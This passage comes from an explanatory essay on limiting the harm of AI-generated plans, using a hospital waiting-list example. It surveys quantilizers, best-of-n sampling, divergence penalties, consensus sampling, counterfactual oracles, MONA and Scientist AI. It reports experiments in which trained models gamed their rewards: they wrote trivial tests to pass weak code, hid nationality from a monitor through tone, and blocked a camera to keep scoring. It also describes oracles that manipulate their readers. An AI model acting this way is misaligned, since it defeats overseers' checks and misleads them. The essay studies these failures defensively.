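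Starting with one hospital also limits the damage. If 100 hospitals each close 20 files on the same day, 2,000 people lose their places before anybody can complain, compared with 20 if one hospital goes first. But ministers may see the average wait fall in the first week and order the other 99 hospitals to follow. Officials can guard against this by deciding beforehand how long the trial will last and which patients they will telephone before extending it.

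Reopening a file restores a patient's place in the queue but not the months they have lost, and by then a tumour may have become inoperable. The ministry could reduce this risk with a small change. When a patient does not reply, the hospital could mark the file as inactive instead of closing it, keep the patient's place and ask their family doctor to contact them. People could then correct a mistake before it causes permanent harm.

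This approach is less useful for the central-control plan, which begins with the step that is hardest to undo. Once the national body controls every hospital's budget and records, anyone who wants to abolish it may need its cooperation. The ministry could give it authority over a few hospitals first, or for one year only, but a small, temporary body may behave well because it needs permission to grow. Its conduct during the trial would then be weak evidence about what it would do with permanent control of every hospital, so officials would have to judge the plan mainly by reading it.

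## Keeping proposals close to what people would propose

Officials would depend less on their own reading of plans if those plans were already unlikely to be catastrophic. One way to achieve this is to limit how far the search can depart from the plans people would write. This limit gives some protection even against harms that no official would recognise, but the protection shrinks as the search gets stronger.

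### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the best-known design of this kind, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans people would write. It ranks these plans by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

Suppose health officials write 1,000 plans and an AI ranks them by the average wait they are expected to produce. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer picks one of the best 10 at random. If the list-cleaning plan ranked first, an AI that always returned the highest-scoring plan would return it, but the quantilizer would do so only one time in 10.

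Let *B*(*x*) be the chance that the base distribution produces plan *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the chance that the quantilizer does. Then:

*Q*(*x*) = *B*(*x*)/*q* if *x* is in the top fraction *q*, and 0 otherwise

So no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. Let *H*(*x*) be the harm that plan *x* would do, on a scale that never goes below zero. Adding up over all plans gives:

Σ *Q*(*x*)*H*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *B*(*x*)*H*(*x*)

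The sum on the right is the expected harm of an ordinary human plan. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times as large when *q* is 0.1, and at most 100 times as large when *q* is 0.01.

This holds even if nobody knows what *H* is. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the objective. If a system may make each plan at most 100 times as likely, it scores best by giving the full increase to the top-ranked plans and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

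### A one-in-a-million catastrophe

Suppose one in a million of the plans people would write is catastrophic. With *q* = 0.01, the chance that a quantilizer draws a catastrophic plan is at most 100 times that, or 1 in 10,000. It is that high only if every catastrophic plan ranks in the top 1%.

Now suppose that the quantilizer makes 10 draws and an official chooses among them. Even if the official always chooses a catastrophic plan when there is one, the chance of choosing one is at most 1 in 1,000, so the guarantee does not depend on human selection. Officials who reject four in five harmful plans, as in the earlier calculation, would lower the chance to about 1 in 5,000.

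Giving the official more options weakens the guarantee. With 1,000 draws, the chance that at least one is catastrophic could be nearly 10%. A stronger search also weakens it. At *q* = 0.00001, the chance of a catastrophic plan could be 10% for a single draw and about 65% for 10 draws.

The bound also holds no matter how the AI ranks the plans. At *q* = 0.01, even a hostile AI that ranked every catastrophic plan at the top could not make such a plan more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. But this is true only if the drafts come from another source and the AI does not control the random draw. If a planner with its own goals writes the drafts, catastrophic plans may already be likely under the base distribution.

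### Harms that people already cause

A quantilizer protects best against actions that people rarely take. In one of MIRI's examples, one option for an AI told to reduce cancer is to cause more deaths from another disease. People would almost never propose this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even if it scores well.

The list-cleaning plan is a harder case because hospitals have made improper changes to waiting lists without AI. If one human plan in 200 would close the files of patients who still need treatment, up to half of the quantilizer's draws at *q* = 0.01 could do so. The central-control plan may be even more common among human plans, since ministers sometimes propose national bodies.

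Lost benefits count as harms too. Suppose 99% of officials' plans have nurses phone patients who have waited a long time, and these calls identify people whose illness is getting worse. The objective does not include the calls, and they take up staff time, so the top 1% of plans might all leave them out.

The plans people would propose also change over time. MIRI's summary discusses whether a cautious system might meet its target by handing the job to an AI that maximises without limit. A quantilizer would avoid this if that step were very unlikely under its base distribution. But many programmers now hand work to AI agents every day, so a base distribution drawn from their plans would include a lot of delegation.

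The ministry does not know how often human plans would be catastrophic, either. If experts checked 3,000 plans and found no catastrophic ones, the ministry could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000. At *q* = 0.01, a rate below 1 in 1,000 guarantees only that the chance of drawing a catastrophic plan is at most 10%. To support a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, experts would have to check about 3 million plans and find none catastrophic, and they would still have to recognise a catastrophic plan when they read one.

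One objection is that if a program could predict an official's plan almost perfectly, the base distribution would contain little except that plan, and quantilizing would achieve nothing. A possible answer is to include plans the official could easily have written if a different idea had come to mind, but somebody then has to decide how much variation to allow.

### Plans that build on each other

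The bound covers only one decision, and the risk accumulates over many. If each plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic, a ministry that carries out 1,000 of them faces a nearly 10% chance of at least one catastrophe.

The risk can grow much faster when several plans cause harm in combination. Suppose that one human plan in 100 transfers a further power to the national body, and that no single transfer does much damage. The chance that five independent human plans would all do this is 1 in 10 billion. But if plans with such transfers shorten waits enough to fill the top 1% every year, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will choose one every year, and the body will have all five powers after five years.

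Something similar can happen within a single plan. If a quantilizer chooses each of 20 steps from the better half of the options, it can double the probability of each step and so make a particular sequence 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, times as likely. The ministry would therefore do better to quantilize whole plans, and ideally whole series of plans, though a series fixed in advance cannot be adjusted as events unfold.

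MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. So the one-in-1,000 figure should be much more reassuring to an official who needs a single plan than to a government that uses the system every week.

### Best-of-n sampling

AI developers already use a method that closely resembles a quantilizer. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can only return an answer the language model wrote, so its chance of returning any particular answer is at most *n* times the language model's chance of writing that answer in one attempt. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. Its answer comes from the top 1% only about 63% of the time, because 100 attempts may not include one that good.

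The same limit applies to people. Officials who choose one of 10 independent draws cannot make any plan more than 10 times as likely as it was in one draw. The factor of 10 in the worked example comes from this limit.

Researchers often describe how far a system has moved from its base by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*Q*‖*B*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) ln(*Q*(*x*)/*B*(*x*))

For each plan, the logarithm measures how much more likely the plan has become. The formula averages this over the plans the new system produces, and the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) bounds the divergence of best-of-*n* by an integral that works out as:

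ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 100 this is about 3.6 nats.

Increasing *n* eventually makes the answers worse if the reward model has flaws. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-*n* falls short of a good comparison system. Leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is at most:

*A*/*n* + ε√*n*

*A* is smaller when the base model writes good answers more often, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers. As the number of attempts increases, the first term shrinks because the attempts are more likely to include a good answer, but the second grows because they are also more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model overrates. With *A* = 10 and ε = 0.01, on a scale where the best possible answer is worth 1, the bound is about 1.03 for 10 attempts, 0.2 for 100 and 1.0 for 10,000.

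Huang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini. When they used the weakest of four reward models to pick the best of 8,192 answers, accuracy was 5.6% lower than without selection. With the largest reward model, it was 13.1% higher.

They also designed an alternative that limits how much more likely any answer can become, however many answers the model writes. With the weakest reward model, accuracy stayed about the same. With the largest, it rose by 12.4%, slightly less than with best-of-*n*. So the limit mainly protects users with a bad reward model, and using a better reward model makes much more difference than adding the limit.

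The ministry could get the same kind of protection by having a model write 10,000 plans and choosing at random from the 100 with the shortest waits. No plan would then be more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the model wrote only one. Taking the plan with the shortest wait of the 10,000 could make a plan 10,000 times as likely.

According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), choosing the top-scoring answer can worsen the exploitation of a flawed reward model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows the reward model's score continuing to rise with *n*, the number of answers sampled, after accuracy has begun to fall. A developer therefore cannot use the score to decide when to stop increasing *n*.

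Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge systems by their win rate, or how often their answers beat others in head-to-head comparisons. They find that best-of-*n* can still exploit the reward model's flaws, and offer a variant that provably does not. But win rate is less suitable for judging a ministry's plans than a chatbot's answers, because it doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are. A system that writes the better plan 99 times out of 100 and a catastrophic one the other time still has a win rate of 99%.

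### Penalties on divergence

When developers train a model on human approval, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises:

average score − β × *D*(*Q*‖*B*)

A larger β keeps the model closer to its base, but unlike the quantilizer's limit, it restricts only the average change across plans. The probability of a rare plan can therefore change enormously while the average change stays small.

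Suppose a base model writes a certain plan once in a billion attempts, and training makes the plan 10 million times as likely, raising its rate to once in 100. If the relative probabilities of all other outputs stay the same, the trained model's KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.15 nats, far less than the 3.6 nats for best-of-100 sampling.

The table compares the limits when one base plan in a million is catastrophic:

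| How the system chooses plans | Highest possible chance of a catastrophic plan |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best of 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ten draws from that quantilizer, then a person who always picks the bad one | 1 in 1,000 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.00001 | 10% |
| Any system within 3.6 nats of the base | About 31% |

The last row is a worst case, and ordinary training may not come close to it. But a ministry that knows only the divergence cannot rule it out.

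Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's scores have a heavy tail, some system can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. The system occasionally produces an answer with an extraordinary score. For example, if the base model produces an answer that scores a million once in 10¹⁸ attempts, a system that produces one once in 10,000 attempts raises the average score by about 100 while diverging from the base model by only about 0.003 nats. If those scores come from errors in the reward model, the system's answers may be no better on average than the base model's.

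The theorem shows that such systems exist but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues also used a search algorithm to look for text that their larger reward model overrated. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests that the loophole was not worth exploiting in that model, although they searched only a tiny part of the possible text.

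They add that a bounded score prevents this particular failure. The ministry's objective is bounded, since the average wait cannot fall below zero. The bound does not change the 31% in the table, which depends only on how rare the catastrophic plans are.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the divergence penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has. The penalty does rule out any plan that the base model would never produce, because a system that could produce such a plan would have infinite divergence from the base model. But it is hard to find a base model that gives dangerous plans a probability of exactly zero.

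### Imitation in unfamiliar situations

In practice, the base is a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a model will rarely rule anything out, because a careful predictor stays uncertain in situations absent from its training data.

Suppose that a cyberattack wipes out every hospital's records, and no official has dealt with anything like it. The officials might be certain that they would never respond by giving an AI permanent control of the hospitals. But there are no examples of their decisions in such a crisis for an imitator to learn from, so it might give this response a probability of 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could then propose it 1% of the time.

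Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. For any plausible explanation, there is another that fits the past equally well but in which people start maximising the score after some new event. If describing the switch takes *k* extra bits, the imitator must give the second explanation at least 1/2ᵏ as much weight as the first. A system can therefore start maximising the score after the event while diverging from the imitator by about *k* bits.

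More data helps very slowly, because an event stops being unprecedented only once it has happened. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral played a student in a conversation and an AI trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and its behaviour could diverge from Mixtral's by a total of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

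With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave empty replies a neutral score of half marks. The teacher used much of its allowance at the start, since continuing the silence took very few more nats once it had started. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently. Another AI judged the original model the better teacher in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

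Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher's behaviour was further from that of real people than from that of the model imitating them. The experiment supports their claim that training can exploit simple behaviour an imitator has not ruled out, but it does not show that this behaviour will be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues note that both Mixtral and the training were too weak to test the full theory.

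Their remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible models of what people would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. If three models of an official put the chance of closing a file at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help instead of acting.

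If one of the models is correct, a system that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real official. The imitator also asks for help less often over time. But nobody has a practical way to build the full version, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a small group of models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include the correct one.

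### Plans that several models would write

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a similar caution without requiring a model of any particular person. It starts with several AI models and assumes that some are safe, without knowing which. Its algorithm keeps an answer only if enough of the models could easily have written it.

Suppose there are three models, at least two of them safe. The algorithm picks a model at random, has it write a plan, and calculates how likely each model was to write that plan. It accepts the plan with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all three. If it rejects the plan, it tries again. After *R* rejections, it stops and gives no answer.

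If one model had a 30% chance of writing a booby-trapped plan and the other two each had a one-in-a-million chance, the algorithm would accept the plan about one time in 100,000. If all three were equally likely to write a plan, the algorithm would always accept it. The overall chance of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average chance for the two safest models.

The algorithm can avoid a harmful output without detecting what is wrong with it. This matters because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, some hidden messages and security flaws are provably undetectable from the output alone, even by a superintelligent reviewer. They tested the algorithm on images from three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. The algorithm returned none in 30 trials at each setting. It gave no answer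 in 37% of trials when allowed one attempt, and always gave an answer when allowed four. However, the tampering source was simple and was not designed to imitate the others.

For the ministry, this would work best against a trap that only one planner would set. But if all three models treat closing files as a normal way to tidy a list, they will agree on the list-cleaning plan.

The algorithm may also nearly always refuse to answer when plans are long, because even harmless models may have almost no chance of writing the same text. Kalai and colleagues expect more agreement on restricted answers, such as yes-or-no decisions, so the ministry could ask the models to choose from a list of measures. If the two safe models overlapped by 20%, the algorithm would refuse to answer at most 35% of the time with 10 attempts and at most about 4% with 30. The additional attempts would also raise the limit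 on risk from 10 to 30 times the risk of the safest models.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm so that it refuses less often. If the algorithm has accepted nothing by the last attempt, it tosses a coin to decide whether to give no answer or return one of the rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance. This could suit a service that needs to give answers, but a ministry can wait for another plan.

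### The cost in usefulness

All these methods can reject an excellent plan because it is unusual. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback, since a lone brilliant model could also be the malicious one. The loss is easiest to calculate for quantilizers, because the limit on bad plans applies equally to good ones.

Let *s* be the share of human plans that would succeed and *h* the share that would be catastrophic. The quantilizer's chance of success is at most *s*/*q*. If the ministry wants a success probability of *P*, it has to set *q* no higher than *s*/*P*, so the best guarantee it can get is:

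chance of catastrophe ≤ *P* × *h*/*s*

Suppose that, of the plans officials would propose, 1 in 100 would halve waiting times and 1 in a million would be catastrophic. If the objective ranks the successful plans first, the ministry can get a plan that almost certainly works, with a catastrophe risk of at most 1 in 10,000. But if only 1 in 10 million of the officials' plans would succeed, even a 50% chance of success requires a *q* so small that the bound on catastrophe exceeds 100% and therefore guarantees nothing.

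Quantilizers are most useful for tasks that people can already do occasionally and would like to do reliably. They offer little for tasks such as whole-brain emulation, because a quantilizer can only find plans in its base distribution, and the plans people would propose may not include a successful one. The dispute about how AI systems weight plans matters less for quantilizers, because their design fixes the weights.

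The ministry could improve the ratio *h*/*s* by taking its drafts from experienced hospital managers instead of from everyone with an opinion about hospitals. It could also break a hard problem into parts that people can solve, although the risks of the separate plans may then multiply. Cohen and colleagues think their own proposal could lead to performance somewhat beyond human level without a catastrophe, but not to the best performance possible.

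The safety comes from the human base distribution, not the random draw. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems about random goals to other ways of making decisions, including quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution. If 99.9% of the plans in such a distribution were harmful, drawing from the top 1% could easily return only harmful plans.

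### Whether current models still have a human-like base

A language model trained only to predict human writing is a natural source of human-like plans. But most people use models that have had a lot of further training, much of it by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for scoring well rather than for resembling what a person would write. The base model in Huang and colleagues' framework can already have had such training, so plans that stay close to it may still be unlike what people would propose.

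The increases in probability from reinforcement learning and from a quantilizer multiply. If reinforcement learning has made a catastrophic plan 10,000 times as likely as it was in human writing, and a quantilizer then multiplies that probability by 100, the most its limit allows, a one-in-a-million plan could become a near certainty.

Further training can also move a model away from its human-like base and make it less dangerous, at least on the kinds of behaviour researchers test for. In the tests of OLMo described earlier, instrumental behaviour became more common partway through training but ended below its starting level.

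It is still unclear how human-like the plans of heavily trained models are. Officials could mix AI drafts with human ones and see whether experienced managers can tell them apart, but a test with a few hundred drafts would be too small to assess plans that turn up once in a million. Using a model trained only to predict text would avoid the effects of later training, but that model would probably write worse plans, and its predictions of what people do in new situations would still be uncertain.

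Training a quantilizer directly is no easier. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called it an open problem.

The ministry has a slow way to make sure its base is human. It could ask 100 officials to each write one plan a week for 10 weeks without help from AI, which would produce 1,000 drafts. An AI could then rank the drafts, and somebody could roll a ten-sided die to choose one of the best 10.

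## Removing the planner's stake in what people do with its plan

A quantilizer cannot produce a plan that no official would have written. For harder tasks, some researchers have tried to change what a planner gains from its proposals. A planner that gains nothing from being believed or obeyed has no reason to set a trap. This helps less with omissions, which need no motive, or with damage done while the planner searches for a plan.

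### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about an AI that answers questions. It is extremely intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Their "counterfactual oracle" has no reason to, because it can earn a reward only when its answer has no readers. It works like this:

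1. Officials ask about something a machine can measure later, such as the number of patients on the waiting list on 1 March.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random draw then decides whether anyone will see it.
3. Usually the draw allows it. The oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do the officials read the answer.
4. Occasionally the draw hides the answer for good, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic program waits until March, compares the answer with the true number, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

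If *F* is the true number and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward is:

*I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

*I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates, such as −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle does best by giving the number it would expect if nobody read its answer. It must answer before the draw, so the officials can usually read the same estimate.

A manipulative answer earns the planner nothing, because the planner is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes this as cutting the causal link from the state of the world in which people read the answer to the reward, which removes the incentive to influence that world.

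Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network published a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the network published a prediction of 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

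An oracle scored on its published predictions could have answered 10.5, which would have come true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate about the world its readers live in, but it gains nothing by changing that world. The inaccuracy is welcome in warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want the predictions to prove false once they have acted on them. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning.

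### Why predictions are easier to score than plans

The automatic program can count patients in March whether or not anybody has read the oracle's forecast, but a plan has no result to measure until somebody carries it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if people still test the treatment when the answer is erased.

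If the oracle wrote the plan itself, an erasure would leave the ministry with a plan that nobody is allowed to read. To score the oracle, a machine would have to carry out the plan unread, which would remove the human choice the arrangement depends on.

The ministry could instead write the plans and ask the oracle to predict their results. If officials ask about 100 plans, and each forecast has a 1% chance of being erased, on average they would have to try one plan without seeing its forecast. That seems acceptable if they have read all the plans and the trial involves one hospital. But learning would be slow, because a ministry that asked one question a week would get a scored answer about once every two years.

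Officials also could not get round an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, suits plans better. It can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. In one example, a funder asks which research project is most likely to succeed, then funds both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. The funder rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The ministry could do the same with a list of measures it understands, trying the oracle's choice in one hospital and a randomly picked measure in another.

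This oracle does have a stake in what people do, because its reward depends on the trial. Its safety comes from having few messages to choose from. Two such oracles, each choosing one of 32 messages, can together send any of 1,024 combined messages, and each might supply half of a harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to check and reward one answer before asking for the next.

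The counterfactual oracle removes the motive for a trap, provided that nobody can fool the scoring program and that training produces a system that pursues only this reward. It does not address omissions. If officials ask only about the average wait, an accurate forecast will make the list-cleaning plan look excellent. The oracle could also still cause harm during the search, since Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it can affect the world only through its answers. If it had a login to the hospitals' systems, it could make its hidden forecast come true by closing files.

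### Judging a step before its results arrive

People can judge a plan without carrying it out, so another approach rewards the AI based on their judgement rather than the plan's result. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano first published in 2014, contrasts this with the usual expectation that advanced machines will pursue goals. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises *V*(*a*), which is how good its human operator would consider *a* on reflection.

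Christiano argued that this would give most of the benefits of pursuing a goal while being easier to define and more tolerant of mistakes. Judging outcomes directly may require evaluating the whole future, whereas an overseer only has to judge the next action and can correct the agent along the way. This works only if the overseer has all the relevant information the agent has. Christiano conceded that a powerful optimizer may exploit flaws in *V*, but he thought agents with goals would have an equally serious version of that problem.

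Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, and γ again reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an approver's opinion:

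*r*₁ + *a*₁

The approval *a*₁ is the approver's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the approver.

Suppose the ministry's planner first defines how hospitals will count waiting times, then writes a plan that officials score by that count. A clear definition earns 0.8 and leads to a plan that earns 0.5. A loose definition, which leaves out patients who have not replied to a text message, earns 0.6 but leads to a plan that earns 1.0. Ordinary training with γ = 1 adds the two scores, so it favours the loose definition, by 1.6 to 1.3. MONA compares only the scores for the definitions themselves, so it favours the clear one, by 0.8 to 0.6, even if no official has understood how the loose one would raise the plan's score.

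### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards. The first two settings used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the programming test, the model wrote 10 test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge rewarded test cases for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and then poor code that passed them. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the set-up somewhat artificial.

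The second test involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor almost never detected. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but questioned the same figures when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

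The third test was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, since the second box was worth up to 100 extra moves. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but with some settings they still performed well without cheating.

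These tests demonstrate the mechanism well because the researchers changed the training rule and not the information it used. But the two language-model tests had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three settings to contain a tempting multi-step cheat. A hospital plan could involve hundreds of steps and cheats that nobody has designed.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approver's opinion in the loan test with the result a fixed copy of the model got when it finished the task. The system being trained soon learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. So if the ministry rewarded early steps by how much waits later fell, it would bring back the incentive MONA is meant to remove.

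Results can indirectly influence even an approver who never sees them. If an official asked a prediction market how well a step would score, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score, and the official would reward the trick without knowing about it. The safest approver asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. This test is very restrictive, because it rules out plans the approver could follow but not complete.

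### What planners lose by looking one step ahead

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Their example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Leading players thought it was a mistake and only later recognised it as brilliant. An approver judging that move in advance would probably have given it a low rating. MONA can still exceed human performance, since people can recognise some good steps they would not have thought of. But it gives up good strategies that nobody understands along with the bad ones.

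Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend this approach for current systems, because they expect that people can detect and fix most cheating for now. They think it could become necessary if AI systems learn to hide cheating from the monitors used to train them.

In the 2021 debate, Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky would object to rewarding approval because training on feedback may produce plans that get good feedback instead of good plans. Yudkowsky restated the objection, saying that a system selected for getting people to press "approve" is still searching for a path to an outcome, namely that they press it.

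Under MONA, the planner gains only from today's approval, so it has no reason to weaken next month's checks or collect passwords for later. It can still gain by misleading today's approver, as Farquhar and colleagues confirm in their own analysis. The experiments in which approval training made people accept more wrong answers involved single answers, so planning less far ahead would not have prevented that result.

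The ministry therefore has to decide what counts as a step. If officials score a finished 80-page plan, the whole plan is one step and MONA adds nothing. If they score each part as the planner writes it, the planner has no incentive to use one part to set up a trick in another. But officials may still approve the file-closing part because it looks routine. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that no single one could do unacceptable damage, but admit that nobody knows how small that would be for an AI far more capable than people.

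Short-sighted training may also fail to produce short-sighted systems. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though their training rewards them for one word or word fragment at a time. Ngo suggested training agents in settings where a long attention span brings no benefit. Yudkowsky replied that one language model trained to attend to about 380 pieces of text at a time, as he remembered it, had later coped with about 4,000. He counted such limits among the sensible precautions but did not think all those precautions together would make a powerful AI safe.

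MONA might also reduce harm during the search, if each command the planner runs counts as a step. An approver who saw the planner use a password it had found to open patient records would score that step badly. The score would make another break-in less likely but would not undo the first.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose separating the knowledge a planner needs from any desire to use it. They argue that an agent must have intelligence, ways to act in the world, and goals to be dangerous. Their "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to state probabilities.

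The Scientist AI has two parts. One produces theories that explain the available data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions using those weights. Suppose two theories fit the hospital data equally well, but one gives a 90% chance that evening scans will exhaust the radiographers and the other gives 10%. The Scientist AI should estimate 50%, while an ordinary neural network might use only the second theory and estimate 10%.

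*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training could keep such a predictor free of goals. The training data would record most documents as things people said. A minister's press release claiming that queues are short would be recorded as "the minister said that queues are short", and the predictor would estimate separately whether they are. This is meant to let the predictor learn about people's aims and lies without imitating them.

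The other requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, in which the effects of the predictor's answers never influence how it learns. The data are fixed before training, and developers cannot choose between two versions by checking which made better forecasts after release. They can, however, add later events to the data for a new predictor. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this system does not need hidden answers to learn from, and it can predict the effects of publishing its own forecasts. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, an explicit rule in the surrounding software chooses between them.

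### Searching with an honest predictor

The ministry still wants a plan. An official could have a program write a million drafts, use the Scientist AI to estimate how likely each is to halve the average wait, and keep the draft with the highest probability. The predictor has no goal, but this process is a search with a strength of about 20 bits relative to the drafting program. The search could easily return the list-cleaning plan, because closing files would meet the target and an honest predictor would therefore give that plan a high probability.

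Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having other software carry out the answers. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2021 about proposals to save the world just by predicting text. He argued that predicting a record of a capable agent's reasoning requires the same general abilities as the agent, so calling the task prediction does not help.

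Bengio and colleagues reply that the same predictor can also estimate each plan's chance of causing harm. Their 2026 design compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if:

log-odds(harm if it answers) − log-odds(harm if it stays silent) > α

If the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and α is ln 2, the system can give an answer that raises the chance to about 2%, but no higher.

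This check can catch omissions, which the counterfactual oracle and MONA do not address. If officials define harm to include a patient who needs treatment losing their place, an honest and well-informed predictor should reject the list-cleaning plan even if the officials do not notice the nineteenth step. But someone has to define the harm, and a plan that harms people in a way the definition leaves out could still pass.

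A strong search also makes the predictor's mistakes matter more. Suppose 900,000 of the million drafts are harmful, and the predictor passes every harmless draft but also one in 1,000 of the harmful ones. Then 100,000 harmless drafts and 900 harmful ones pass, so a draft chosen at random from these has less than a 1% chance of being harmful. But if the official takes the draft with the highest predicted chance of success, and harmful plans succeed more often, that draft may well be one of the 900. Choosing at random from the drafts that are likely enough to work would be safer.

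The same check could apply to actions during a search. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a setup where a separate program proposes an action, such as installing a software update, and the predictor forecasts the consequences. If the ministry's drafting program had to submit every command this way, the predictor could stop it from opening the patient records.

### How far the safety argument reaches

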